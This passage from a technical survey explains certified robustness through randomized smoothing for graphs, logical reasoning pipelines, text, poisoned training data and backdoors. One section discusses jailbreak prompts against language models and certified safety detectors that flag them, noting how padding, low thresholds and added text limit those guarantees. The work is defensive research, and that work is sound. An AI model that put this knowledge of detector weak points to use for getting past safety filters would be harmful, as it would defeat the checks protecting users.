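| Random deletion with repair | 79.3 | 73.8 | 70.4 | 68.5 | 66.0 |

The GNNCert figures cover both added and deleted edges, while those for random deletion cover only deleted ones. GNNCert also takes only 0.02 seconds, compared with 21 seconds for 10,000 noisy graphs. But with 20 votes, an attacker who changes ten edges can turn even a unanimous result into a tie, so almost no predictions are certified against ten changes. Using more subgraphs would raise this limit but leave fewer edges in each. At T = 20, the average node already has only 0.3 neighbours per subgraph, compared with 5.7 in the full graph.

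AGNNCert, which Jiate Li and Binghui Wang proposed in 2025, extends the method to added and deleted nodes and to changed node features. Lai and colleagues ran it on Amazon2M, a graph with 2.4 million nodes and 62 million edges, using 100 subgraphs. The version that divides edges was 84.2% accurate without an attack and had a certified accuracy of 83.0% for 30 changed edges. Training and testing together took just under an hour. The average node has about 50 neighbours in the full graph, but dividing the edges among 100 subgraphs leaves it with about one neighbour for every two subgraphs, so the base classifier has to rely mainly on each node's own features.

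## How is reasoning over a graph certified when edge weights change?

Edges often have weights, such as the travel time on a road. A measurement error or an attacker may change these weights without adding or removing edges. The weights of a graph with d edges form a vector of d numbers. A route planner maps this vector to one of finitely many routes, so it can serve as a base classifier. The Gaussian theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies because it assumes nothing about the classifier. To smooth the planner, one adds Gaussian noise to every weight, runs the planner on many such noisy copies of the graph and returns the most common route.

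### Two routes

Suppose two separate routes lead from a depot to a hospital. Each has four edges, and they take 10 and 12 minutes. With noise of σ = 1 on all eight weights, the difference between the two times has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √8 = 2.83. The shorter route therefore wins with probability

p_A = Φ(2/2.83) = 0.76,

and the certified L2 radius is σΦ⁻¹(0.76) = 0.707.

This radius is exact because comparing two sums is a linear classification. Adding 0.25 to each edge of the shorter route and subtracting 0.25 from each edge of the longer one makes both take 11 minutes, and the L2 size of that change is √(8 × 0.25²) = 0.707. With 100,000 noisy graphs, the allowance for sampling error reduces the radius to about 0.69.

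The smallest change in ℓ2 norm that produces a tie is spread evenly across the edges of both routes. A delay on a single road would have to reach 2 minutes. Small changes across all edges can more easily produce a tie when the routes are longer. If each route has 50 edges and the gap is still 2 minutes, the tie is only 2/√100 = 0.2 away.

This small problem doesn't need smoothing, since (12 − 10)/√8 gives the distance to the tie directly. Smoothing is useful for planners without such a formula, such as a neural network trained to imitate a route-finding algorithm. The certificate is then usually looser than in the example, particularly if many answers are almost equally good. Suppose there are ten separate 12-minute routes instead of one. The 10-minute route then gets only 32% of the votes at σ = 1, and each of the others gets about 7%. The two-class formula gives no certificate, and the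 full formula gives a radius of 0.52, although the nearest tie is still 0.707 away.

### Negative weights, proportional changes and missing edges

Gaussian noise can make a travel time negative, and some route-finding algorithms fail on negative weights. To prevent this, the base function replaces negative weights with zero after the noise is added. This step and the planner together are still a function of the noisy weights, so the theorem holds. If we instead redrew the noise until every weight was positive, the proof would not apply, because it compares two shifted copies of the same distribution and redrawing would change the shape of the noise for weights near zero.

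An error of one minute matters more on a two-minute road than on a two-hour one. To cover proportional changes, one can smooth the logarithms of the weights. Each noisy weight is then the original multiplied by e^ε, which is always positive, and the certificate covers every set of new weights w′ with

√( log(w′₁/w₁)² + log(w′₂/w₂)² + … ) < R.

Suppose each edge takes 2.5 minutes on the shorter route and 3 minutes on the longer one. With noise of σ = 0.2 added to the logarithms of the travel times, the shorter route gets about 90% of the votes, which gives a radius of about 0.25. One travel time can then change by a factor of up to e^0.25 = 1.28, or all eight by about 9% each, without changing the smoothed answer. The smallest change that makes the routes tie has size 0.258, so the certificate is again almost exact.

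Neither version covers a new road, because an edge that does not exist has no entry in the vector, and a fast new road could change the best route. Giving the missing road a placeholder weight of 1,000 minutes does not help, because opening it as a 1-minute road is a change of 999, far outside any realistic radius. Closing such a road is an equally large change. If weights measure the strength of a connection, a missing edge can count as a weight of zero, and the certificate then covers weak new connections. But the noise then connects every pair of nodes. When edges can be added or removed, *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020) favors the random additions and deletions described in the previous section.

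### Networks that supply the weights

In some systems, the graph's weights come from neural networks, and the attacker alters the networks' input image. *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) certifies such a system, which has a sensing part and a reasoning part. The sensing part is a set of networks, called sensors, that each output a confidence in one statement, such as "this is a stop sign" or "this sign is octagonal". The reasoning part combines these confidences with rules known to be true.

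The reasoning part is a Markov logic network, a set of logical rules with a weight on each. A "world" is one way of making every statement true or false. Its probability is

P(world) = exp( sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities of all worlds add up to 1. A rule with a large weight makes worlds that break it very unlikely but not impossible. One can draw the network as a factor graph, which links each rule to the statements in it. A sensor enters as one more rule. If its confidence is z, its statement gets the weight log(z/(1 − z)), so that without any other rules the statement would be true with probability z.

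An attack on the image therefore becomes a change of weights, and a certificate has to limit that change. Smoothing can do this because, as Zargarbashi and colleagues put it, it certifies the expectation of any bounded function, and a confidence always lies between 0 and 1. The certificate takes four steps:

1. Average each sensor's confidence over many noisy copies of the image.
2. For an image change of length r, calculate the lowest and highest value that each average z can take, Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) + r/σ).
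3. Convert these limits into limits on the sensor weights.
4. Find the lowest probability that the predicted answer can have for any weights within the limits. If it still beats its rivals, the prediction is safe.

In a stop sign example, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5. The only rule, with weight 3, is that a sign is a stop sign if and only if it is octagonal.

| | Original image | Worst case after the change |
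|---|---|---|
| Confidence in "stop sign" | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Confidence in "octagonal" | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Probability of "stop sign" after reasoning | 0.98 | 0.66 |

The stop-sign sensor alone has a certified radius of 0.42, so an attack of length 0.5 might defeat it. With the rule, the answer is safe up to 0.61.

Step 4 only has to check the extreme values. If all other weights stay fixed, raising one sensor's weight either only raises or only lowers the probability of an answer, so that probability is lowest when every sensor's weight is at one of its two limits. In the example, this happens when both sensors are at their lower limits. With many sensors, it may not be obvious which limit gives the lower probability for each, and L sensors have 2ᴸ combinations of limits.

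The result is conservative because it assumes the attacker can push every sensor to its limit at once, which may be impossible with a single change to the image. If the two sensors are most sensitive in perpendicular directions, pushing both to their limits would take a change of length r√2, not r. Sampling makes the result more conservative, because the permitted failure probability must be divided among the sensors.

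### Why exact certification is hard

Yang and colleagues prove that certifying the robustness of a Markov logic network is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Nobody knows a fast general method for counting them.

A small construction illustrates the connection. Let F be a formula with K solutions. Add a statement t, and use rules with enormous weights to ensure that F holds in every world where t is true, and that only one world remains where t is false. Finally, let a sensor for t make that one world c times as likely as each of the others. The probability of t is then

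P(t) = K/(K + c),

so the network answers "t is true" exactly when K is greater than c. Suppose a program could certify whether this answer stays the same while the sensor's confidence in t falls from 0.29 to 0.22, which raises c from 2.5 to 3.5. If the answer changes, F has exactly three solutions. Asking similar questions and halving the range each time would count the solutions of any formula.

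The hardness result concerns the worst case; with only ten statements, a computer can go through all 1,024 worlds. Guided by this result, Yang and colleagues derive upper and lower bounds for the general problem instead of an exact answer, and analyse different regimes of the model separately. They call this the first certified robustness bound for Markov logic networks. In experiments on five datasets, including large images and text, they found significantly higher certified robustness with reasoning than with the best methods that learn from data alone.

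### When rules help

A rule can also shrink the certified radius. In the stop-sign example, if the octagon sensor's average confidence is 0.6 instead of 0.95, the answer's certified radius is only 0.28, less than the stop-sign sensor's own 0.42, because the attacker can target the weaker octagon sensor. For a two-way rule like this one, reasoning enlarges the certified radius exactly when the second sensor's own radius is larger than the first's.

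The direction of a rule matters too. "Every stop sign is octagonal" can only lower the probability of "stop sign", however confident the octagon sensor is, because the rule allows other signs to be octagonal. The rule therefore helps protect other signs from being misread as stop signs. If an attack on a speed-limit sign raises the confidence in "stop sign" to 0.6 while the octagon sensor stays at 0.1, the rule reduces the probability of "stop sign" to 0.18, so the attacker would have to fool both sensors. To protect a stop sign from being misread, the network also needs rules about the other signs, such as "every speed-limit sign is round".

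A false rule can lead to a wrong prediction that is certified as robust. For example, if a country also uses octagonal signs for another purpose, the two-way rule may cause those signs to be classified as stop signs with a large certified radius.

An earlier system, which had no certificates, provides some evidence about real sensors. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (2021) tested road-sign classifiers against attacks that imitate effects such as fog, snow and image compression. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two versions of the main sensor, with and without the rules.

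| Main sensor | Images | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | clean | 99.4 | 98.3 |
| Ordinary training | weaker fog | 77.6 | 84.0 |
| Ordinary training | stronger snow | 45.3 | 57.8 |
| Adversarial training | clean | 93.7 | 96.8 |
| Adversarial training | stronger snow | 51.8 | 60.4 |

The rules lowered accuracy by about one percentage point where the main sensor was almost perfect, and raised it wherever the sensor made many mistakes. Those cases included clean images for the second sensor, which adversarial training had made less accurate.

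### CARE: approximate reasoning

*CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier attempts to gain robustness from reasoning as limited to relatively small problems. Its largest example is AwA2, a dataset of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. One sensor identifies the animal, 85 recognise attributes such as "furry", and 28 recognise broader groups such as "big cat". Their confidences cover 163 statements, which 1,590 rules connect. Even if exactly one of the 50 animal statements is true, there are about 5 × 10³⁵ possible worlds, too many to enumerate for exact inference.

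CARE replaces exact inference with a graph neural network. It has one node for each statement and an edge between two statements that occur in the same rule. It receives the sensors' confidences and returns a corrected probability for every statement, in a time that grows only in proportion to the number of edges. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the rule weights fixed, and train the graph network to match the Markov logic network's probabilities. A second term in the loss rewards correct answers on the labelled training images.
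2. Keep the graph network fixed, and adjust the rule weights to fit its output.

The approximation loses information because it treats the statements as independent, apart from requiring that the probabilities of the 50 animals add up to 1. Suppose the only possible worlds are "panda and furry" and "neither", each with probability 0.5. An independent approximation with the correct probability for each statement assigns probability 0.25 to "panda but not furry", which the rules forbid.

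CARE's certificate remains valid despite the approximation because Zhang and colleagues apply smoothing at a different point. They add noise to the image, run all the sensors and the graph network on each noisy copy, and count votes for the final animal. The whole pipeline is the base classifier, so the radius theorem applies regardless of how the pipeline computes its prediction. The proof does not analyse the inference, so it avoids the hardness result. It also avoids assuming that an attacker can push every sensor to its limit at once.

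The certificate protects the vote of the approximate pipeline, and exact inference might give a different animal or a smaller radius. The certificate also does not guarantee that the output obeys any rule. Poor inference by the graph network lowers certified accuracy but does not make the certificate false. In the approach of Yang and colleagues, however, approximation error can invalidate the certificate. If the stop-sign probability of 0.66 came from an approximation that could be wrong by 0.2, the true value might be 0.46, and the certificate would fail unless it subtracted the error.

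Zhang and colleagues certified 500 AwA2 photographs with 10,000 noisy copies each. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at σ = 1.

| Method | Radius 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 59.6 | 40.8 | 22.8 |
| Weighted ensemble of networks | 62.2 | 41.8 | 26.8 |
| Training for consistent answers under noise | 54.0 | 44.0 | 36.0 |
| One network trained on the animals and the knowledge labels | 51.6 | 45.0 | 34.0 |
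| CARE | 87.0 | 78.2 | 61.8 |

The fourth row is the most informative comparison because that network also learned from the extra labels. The extra labels alone therefore do not explain the gain, and neither does combining several networks that all perform the same task.

Part of the explanation is probably that AwA2 defines attributes for each species rather than each photograph, so every animal has a fixed list of 85 yes-or-no answers. The attribute sensors work like an error-correcting code, in which a message stays readable after a few digits have changed. An attacker has to alter many answers consistently to turn one animal's list into another's. However, CARE requires a lot of computation, because it runs 114 sensors, each with a ResNet-50 architecture, on every noisy copy. This comes to over a million network runs for one photograph.

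The gains on the other datasets vary with how much the rules add:

| Dataset | Certified change | Best earlier method | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word50, pictures of 50 five-letter words | L2 radius 0.5 | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| PDF malware | 7 changed features | 22.6% | 54.5% |
| GTSRB, road signs | L2 radius 0.4 | 83.3% | 84.4% |

Word50 suits the method especially well because only 50 of the almost 12 million possible five-letter strings are permitted words. A few letters usually identify the word, and the rest can help correct mistakes. On road signs, where the earlier method already certified most images, the rules add about one percentage point. The malware features are either present or absent, so that certificate uses random replacement of features instead of Gaussian noise.

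*COLEP* (2024) again calculates limits on the probabilities after reasoning. It uses probabilistic circuits, which are networks of sums and products that make exact inference fast as long as the circuit stays small. It outputs a set of labels built to contain the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%, on average over inputs. COLEP uses the lower and upper limits on each class's probability to calculate how far an attack could reduce the chance that the set contains the true label. It certified a higher chance than a smoothing method without rules.

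### Knowledge graphs: noise on embeddings

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (Paris, capital of, France), where the relation is the edge between two entities. A model can answer a query such as (Paris, capital of, ?) by giving every entity a vector, called an embedding, and scoring how well each candidate completes the triple. *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies Gaussian smoothing to these models by adding noise to the entity embeddings, leaving the edges unchanged.

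For each query, they draw 1,000 noise samples, count the votes for the correct entity, and compute the usual two-class radius from that count. They state that the model itself keeps its answer within this radius, but the theorem guarantees that only for the smoothed model.

Song and colleagues also propose a training method that adds noise to the embeddings and trains the model so that the slope of its score points back towards the original embedding. They tested it with two existing models, TuckER and HousE, on FB15k-237, a standard set of facts with 237 relations. The first measure in the table is the mean reciprocal rank under noise, which is 1 if the correct entity always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The noise was much stronger for HousE than for TuckER.

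| Model | Mean reciprocal rank under noise | Certified accuracy at radius 0 | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuckER | 0.141 | 25.3% | 0.520σ |
| TuckER with the new training | 0.286 | 25.3% | 0.526σ |
| HousE | 0.210 | 26.3% | 0.572σ |
| HousE with the new training | 0.263 | 26.6% | 0.578σ |

The training doubled TuckER's score under random noise but hardly changed either model's certificates. The evidence that it improves robustness therefore comes from tests with random noise, not from certificates or attacks. On data without noise, the training improved results by only about 0.4%, which Song and colleagues call a limitation.

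HousE has a positive radius on only about a quarter of the queries, so its average radius on those is well above its overall average, at about 2.2σ. This is close to the maximum of 2.46σ for 1,000 samples, which means the model answers some queries almost identically under every noise sample, while it gets no certificate on the rest.

The certificate covers small errors in the stored embeddings, but its radius is difficult to translate into a number of false facts that the model could tolerate. Someone who inserts a false triple changes the training data, and retraining could then move many embeddings by any distance.

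## How does smoothing protect against changed text and poisoned training data?

Gaussian noise suits inputs made of numbers, but a text is a sequence of tokens, such as words, parts of words or characters. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program file whose first four bytes are 78, 74, 2D and 00 in hexadecimal. Adding (−0.09, 0.07, 0.01, 0.1) to these bytes is a tiny change in L2 distance, but the result is no longer a sequence of bytes. Numbering the words of a language does not help, because the difference between two words' numbers is unrelated to their meanings.

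L2 distance also cannot compare sequences of different lengths. Inserting one word at the start of an article shifts every later word by one position, so a position-by-position comparison shows changes almost everywhere. Certificates for text therefore count edits, and the noise used depends on the kind of edit.

| Perturbation set | Noise |
|---|---|
| some words replaced by listed synonyms | replace words with random synonyms |
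| up to r tokens replaced by anything | hide or replace random tokens |
| up to r insertions, deletions and replacements | delete random tokens |

### Replaced words and tokens

SAFER, which Mao Ye and others published in 2020, gives every word a list of similar words and randomly replaces each word with one from its list. Suppose the lists for "film" and "movie" have 20 words each and share 18. The distributions of replacements for the two words then overlap by 90%. If an attacker makes three swaps like "film" for "movie", the distributions of noisy texts still overlap by 0.9³, or about 73%. The winning class A therefore loses at most 27 percentage points, so it keeps its majority if it starts with more than 77% of the vote. The guarantee covers only words on the lists, which excludes most typing errors.

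If an attacker can replace a token with any other token, the defense is to hide tokens at random, as already described for pixels. If the noise hides each token with probability p, it hides all r changed tokens with probability pʳ, and A is safe if p_A > 1.5 − pʳ. With p = 0.8, this guarantee covers at most three changed tokens, even when the vote is unanimous (p_A = 1).

### Random deletion

RS-Del deletes each token with probability p and joins the remaining tokens. Although it only deletes tokens, it also protects against insertions and replacements. The proof uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both the original and changed texts. If the noise deletes every token outside this subsequence, both texts can be shortened to the same set of possible texts.

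Suppose an attacker inserts r tokens. The noise deletes all of them with probability pʳ, and what remains is then an ordinary noisy copy of the original. A therefore keeps at least a share pʳ · p_A. Similar arguments give the other conditions for a majority vote:

- For r insertions, pʳ must be at least 0.5/p_A.
- For r deletions, pʳ must be at least 2(1 − p_A).
- For r replacements, or any mixture of r edits, pʳ must be at least 1.5 − p_A.

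The table shows the largest number of edits covered when A has 95% of the vote.

| Deletion probability | Insertions only | Deletions only | Any edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 21 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 63 | 229 | 59 |

Huang and colleagues applied the method to MalConv, a neural network that detects malware from a program's bytes. The smoothed network reached 91% certified accuracy for up to 128 edited bytes, with roughly a thousand runs per file. Checking every possible combination of edits would take more than 10³⁰⁸ runs. With a majority vote, a certificate for 128 edits requires a deletion probability of at least 99.46%, so the network has to recognise malware from about one byte in 200. Each run is faster, however, because the files are shorter.

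Two options make the method more useful for detecting malware. The detector can use a threshold that gives malicious files larger radii and harmless files smaller ones, since an attacker has little reason to make a harmless program look malicious. The noise can also delete whole machine instructions instead of single bytes, so that the certificate counts changed instructions, which is closer to how attackers edit programs.

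Such high deletion rates leave too little of a short text. Deleting 90% of the words leaves 100 words of a 1,000-word article but only two of a 20-word sentence. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore varies the deletion probability with the length of the text. Inserting a word changes the length and so the deletion probability. The proof accounts for this by covering every combination of up to r insertions, deletions and replacements, and comparing the original with a text of the resulting length at the deletion rate for that length.

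On four language tasks, the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude, which corresponds to a modest number of extra edits. In a text of 200 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, each additional replacement multiplies the number of possible texts by more than a million, so five more replacements are enough for an increase of that size.

### Safety detectors for language models

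A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse, often because the attacker has added text to the request. SmoothLLM defends against jailbreaks by running the model on randomly altered copies of the prompt. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out SmoothLLM's guarantee, which assumes that the added text is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails once k of the text's characters have changed. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that survive such changes.

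Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, do not rely on this assumption. They certify a safety detector, a language model instructed to judge whether a prompt is harmful, rather than the model that answers. The smoothed detector averages the detector's score over noisy copies of the prompt and flags the prompt if the average reaches a threshold. In the main test, they used a million noisy copies of each of 50 harmful requests, changing each token with probability 0.1.

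With GPT-4o as the detector, the average certified radius was 2.02 replaced tokens when the noise substituted random tokens and 2.00 when it hid tokens. For three smaller models, the averages ranged from 1.00 to 1.92. The certificates do not cover insertions or deletions.

Even these small radii depend on a very low threshold of 0.000046. If the detector answers yes or no, the smoothed version flags a prompt when the detector flags at least about one in 22,000 noisy copies. Suppose the detector flags every noisy copy of the original request, and an attacker replaces r tokens. The noise hides all the replaced tokens in a fraction 0.1ʳ of the copies, so the detector still flags those copies. For four tokens this fraction is 0.0001, which is above the threshold. With a threshold of one half, the guarantee would not cover even one replaced token, because the noise hides that token in only a tenth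 of the copies. Chen and colleagues found that raising the threshold to 0.1 reduced the average radius to zero for both kinds of noise.

The number of samples also limits the radius. After a million unanimous votes, the lower confidence bound on p_A is about 0.000005 below 1. After 10,000, it is 0.00046 below 1, which is more than the 0.0001 that four replaced tokens leave, so the largest possible radius for hidden tokens drops from four to three. Across six configurations, the average radius dropped from 1.64 to 1.39.

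Because the threshold is so low, a harmless prompt also counts as harmful if one in 22,000 of its noisy copies is flagged. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using ordinary prompts, but did not measure the false alarm rate on a separate set of prompts. If the share of flagged copies is exactly at the threshold, a system needs to check about 100,000 copies to have a 99% chance of finding even one that is flagged.

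### When added words change the meaning

Chen and colleagues appended 20 repetitions of a padding string to each request so that they could represent text added at the end as replaced padding. They left the first ten tokens of the request unchanged and applied noise with probability 0.25 to the rest, including the padding. With Llama-3-8B as the detector, the average radius was 6.41 tokens for random replacement and 6.57 for hiding. This radius counts replacements within the noisy region, so it does not cover added text of arbitrary length.

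More noise makes the radius larger. Hiding half of the tokens after the first ten raised it to 12.35, and hiding all of them made it infinite, because the detector then reads only the first ten tokens and nothing after them can affect its answer. But if someone adds an instruction to refuse the request and explain why it is dangerous, the prompt is arguably harmless, yet the certificate guarantees that the detector will still flag it.

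The same problem arises at small radii. Inserting "not" into a film review can reverse its meaning, so a sentiment classifier certified against one inserted word may be guaranteed to give the wrong answer. Many harmful requests depend on two pieces of information, such as an action and its target. If removing two tokens makes such a request harmless, a correct detector can have a radius of at most one. From their own reading of the 50 requests, Chen and colleagues estimate an average limit of 2.12 tokens, so the GPT-4o result of 2.02 is already close to it.

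Longer prompts leave more room for improvement. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, their estimated limit rose to 14.60 tokens, but the certificate for random replacement reached only 6.62 at a noise probability of 0.25. Noise applied equally to every token often destroys the few that carry the harmful meaning. Chen and colleagues suggest noise that depends on the content, but don't establish how to certify it.

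### Certified Semantic Smoothing

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, February 2026) reports a much larger figure, an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens for Llama-3-8B. Its method, Certified Semantic Smoothing, first fine-tunes the model to cope with incomplete text. It then makes copies of the prompt that keep the system's instructions but hide a random part of the user's text, and takes a majority vote across them on whether to refuse. The reported radius is for copies that keep 70% of the user's tokens.

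That radius cannot be correct. If each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, a changed token appears in 70% of the copies. A base classifier that switches its answer whenever that token appears would reverse even a unanimous vote, so no certificate based on votes alone can guarantee robustness to even one changed token.

The error is in the theorem, which does not match its proof. If ρ is the probability that a copy hides all the changed tokens, the proof requires A's lead to exceed 2(1 − ρ), while the theorem requires only 1 − 2ρ. For one changed token, ρ is 0.3, so the lead must exceed 0.4 under the theorem but 1.4 under the proof, which is impossible. Even the incorrect formula allows at most seven changed tokens with the paper's 100,000 samples and a failure probability of 0.001.

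To give a valid certificate, the method has to hide more than half of the text. Keeping 10% of the tokens could certify against up to six changes, but Cheng and colleagues report that this lowers the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, to 34.2%, compared with 67.9% when 70% of the tokens are kept. Guessing would give 25%, since each question has four options. The method may still be a useful empirical defence, since it cut the success rate of one automated attack from 84.2% to 1.2%.

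### Voting over models instead of inputs

In data poisoning, an attacker alters the training data to change what the trained model does. A smoothing guarantee can cover a whole training procedure, so a defender can add noise to the training set instead of the test input. The defender trains one model on each noisy training set and takes a vote over the models' predictions.

The certificate guarantees that no permitted change to the training data would have changed this particular decision. *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) describes this as useful for loan or parole decisions, where the person affected wants to know that nobody tampered with the data to force a result.

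The obvious difficulty is cost. Running a network 100,000 times is feasible, but training 100,000 networks usually is not.

### Flipped labels

To protect against an attacker who can change some of the training labels but not the images, smoothing randomly flips each label with a fixed probability. With two classes, the calculation is the same as for flipped graph edges. At a flip probability of 0.3, a prediction with 95% of the vote is again guaranteed to stay the same if the attacker changes up to four labels.

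Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid repeated training by using a simpler model. A fixed network first turns each image into a list of features. This network must be trained on other data or without labels, so that the attacker's labels cannot influence it. A least-squares classifier then learns to separate the two classes. For a given test image, it computes a weighted sum of the training labels, each 0 or 1, and returns class 1 if the sum is at least one half.

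Suppose three training images have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and labels of 1, 1 and 0. The weighted sum of the labels is 0.9, so the prediction is class 1. Flipping only the second label reduces the sum to 0.6 and leaves the prediction unchanged, while flipping only the first reduces it to 0.3 and changes the prediction. The weights do not depend on the labels, so the program computes them once, and "training" on another noisy set of labels takes only one more sum.

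Even this sampling is unnecessary. The noise flips each label independently, so a standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, limits the probability that the sum falls on the wrong side of one half, and the resulting certificate has no chance of being wrong.

Rosenfeld tested the method on the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST. Once an attacker had flipped 4% of the labels, or roughly 500 of 13,000, an ordinary neural network did worse than guessing. The smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 75% against the same number of flips. With more label noise, certified accuracy fell more slowly as flips increased, but accuracy without an attack was lower.

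### Subsets of the training data

Defending against an attacker who can change whole training examples, including the images, requires another kind of randomness. In bagging, each model trains on a small random sample of the data. If the attacker has changed 50 of 50,000 examples, a random sample of 500 contains none of the changed ones with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 0.61. By the same argument as for hidden tokens, the result is safe if A has more than 89% of the votes. Because the samples do not depend on the test input, the same models can vote on every input, but the confidence bound still requires many models.

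Deep Partition Aggregation, a 2021 method by Levine and Feizi, divides the data into fixed parts and trains one model on each. Adding or removing one example affects only one part, so a lead of more than 2R votes protects the prediction against R such changes, as in GNNCert. Replacing an example can count as two changes if the new version belongs in a different part. With 100 models, a unanimous vote protects against 49 changes. The certificate is exact, and one training pass over all 100 parts processes no more data than one pass for a single model trained on the full dataset. However, each of the 100 models learns from only 1% of the data.

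### Backdoors

A backdoor attack alters both the training data and the test input. The attacker adds a mark to some training images so that the model learns to associate the mark with a certain class, and later adds the same mark to the image to be classified.

RAB, by Maurice Weber and others, adds Gaussian noise to the training images, trains many models, and takes a vote among them. It treats the training set as one long vector, so the certified radius limits the total L2 change across all the images. For example, adding a mark of size 0.2 to each of 100 images produces a total change of 0.2 × √100 = 2.0. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, which compare an input with stored examples, an exact calculation replaces the repeated training. But *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) points out that RAB's definition of robustness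 does not cover joint changes to the training data and the test input.

The 2026 paper covers both changes by combining random training with Gaussian noise on the test image. One version uses differentially private training, known as DP-SGD. On CIFAR-10, each training step works as follows:

1. Include each of the 50,000 training images in the batch with probability 0.00256, which gives 128 images on average.
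2. For each image in the batch, compute the gradient (the direction in which it would change the model), and shorten it to a length of at most 1.
3. Add up the gradients, add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3, and update the model.

An image that the attacker adds rarely enters a batch, and when it does, its effect is small compared with the noise. The paper observes that, at these settings, each step behaves almost like Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3/0.00256 ≈ 1,172 on the number of added or removed images. Ten passes through the data take about 3,900 steps. By the privacy rule for combining noisy steps, the whole training run then acts like a single step with a standard deviation of about 19. If σ is the noise level on the test image and r is the size of its change, a two-class prediction is safe against R added or removed images roughly when

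√( (R/19)² + (r/σ)² ) < Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The paper's actual certificate is more exact. It uses the complete list of privacy constants for each random step and combines the lists numerically, always rounding so that the guarantee stays valid. Unlike the rule for Gaussian steps, this method works for mixtures of different kinds of noise. It requires a separate calculation for each of the R + 1 ways to split R into additions and removals.

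The second version trains a separate model on each of N disjoint parts of the data, as in Deep Partition Aggregation, and adds noise to the test image. The attacker controls at most R/N of the models, and the usual half-space calculation applies to the rest. The table shows the largest change to the test image that each version covers for two classes and p_A = 0.95. The values for private training come from the approximate formula.

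| Training examples added or removed | 100 separate parts | Private training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64σ | 1.64σ |
| 10 | 1.45σ | 1.56σ |
| 20 | 1.22σ | 1.25σ |
| 30 | 0.90σ | 0.38σ |
| 40 | 0.42σ | none |

The comparison assumes the same vote for both, which may not hold in practice. The number of models also affects them differently. With separate parts, only 100 models need training, and each vote uses one of them at random on a fresh noisy copy of the test image, so collecting 100,000 votes takes little computation.

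Private training needs a newly trained model for every independent vote. Votes from one model on many noisy images are not independent, because they all depend on the same training run. At a failure probability of 0.001, 100 unanimous models certify at most 1.50 standard deviations, or about 28 added or removed images if the test image stays unchanged. With 1,000 unanimous models, this limit rises to about 46 images. The paper acknowledges the computational burden but notes that the models can be trained in advance and in parallel.

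The paper also corrects a certificate for private training that Shijie Liu and others published in 2023. The certificate's proof assumed that r poisoned examples could shift the sum of the gradients no further than one example could, but they can shift it r times as far.

All the networks in the paper's experiments started from a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet. The certificates cover changes to the CIFAR-10 or MNIST training data, but not poisoning of the ImageNet photographs used in that earlier training.

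## What does a certificate leave unprotected?

A certificate covers one smoothed classifier, one input and one perturbation set, but people who run a classifier usually want to know more broadly whether they can trust its answers. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. They accept the theorems but warn of "security theater", in which users take more reassurance from the word "guarantee" than the mathematics justifies. Their objections apply even to valid certificates, so they are separate from rounding errors and miscounted votes, which can make a certificate false.

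### Changes outside the ball

An attacker can choose a change that the certificate does not cover. The Shadow Attack, introduced in *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020), searches for a change that makes the base classifier return the same wrong class on hundreds of noisy copies of an image. To keep the change hard to notice, penalties favour changes that vary smoothly across the image, barely shift the average colours, and affect red, green and blue alike. The change can still be large in L2 norm. In one example, the smoothed ImageNet classifier labels an altered image of a black swan as a hook.

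These wrong predictions come with certificates. The table compares the average certified radius of natural images with that of the altered ones.

| Dataset | σ | Natural images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

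On CIFAR-10, the altered images have larger radii on average, so a large radius doesn't indicate that an image is unaltered. On ImageNet, their average radii are larger only at the lowest noise level, but the attack tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes, and a fuller search might find larger radii. Ghiasi and colleagues stress that the certificates are still technically correct, because the original image lies outside the certified ball.

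In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), Mangal, Leino and colleagues defend robustness within the ℓp ball as a minimal requirement, because a classifier that fails after a tiny L2 change is unsafe whatever else it withstands. They also doubt that anyone can formally define which images people would call the same. If a second network judged similarity, an attacker could fool both networks at once. Certificates based on a generative model have a related limit, since they cover only changes the model can represent.

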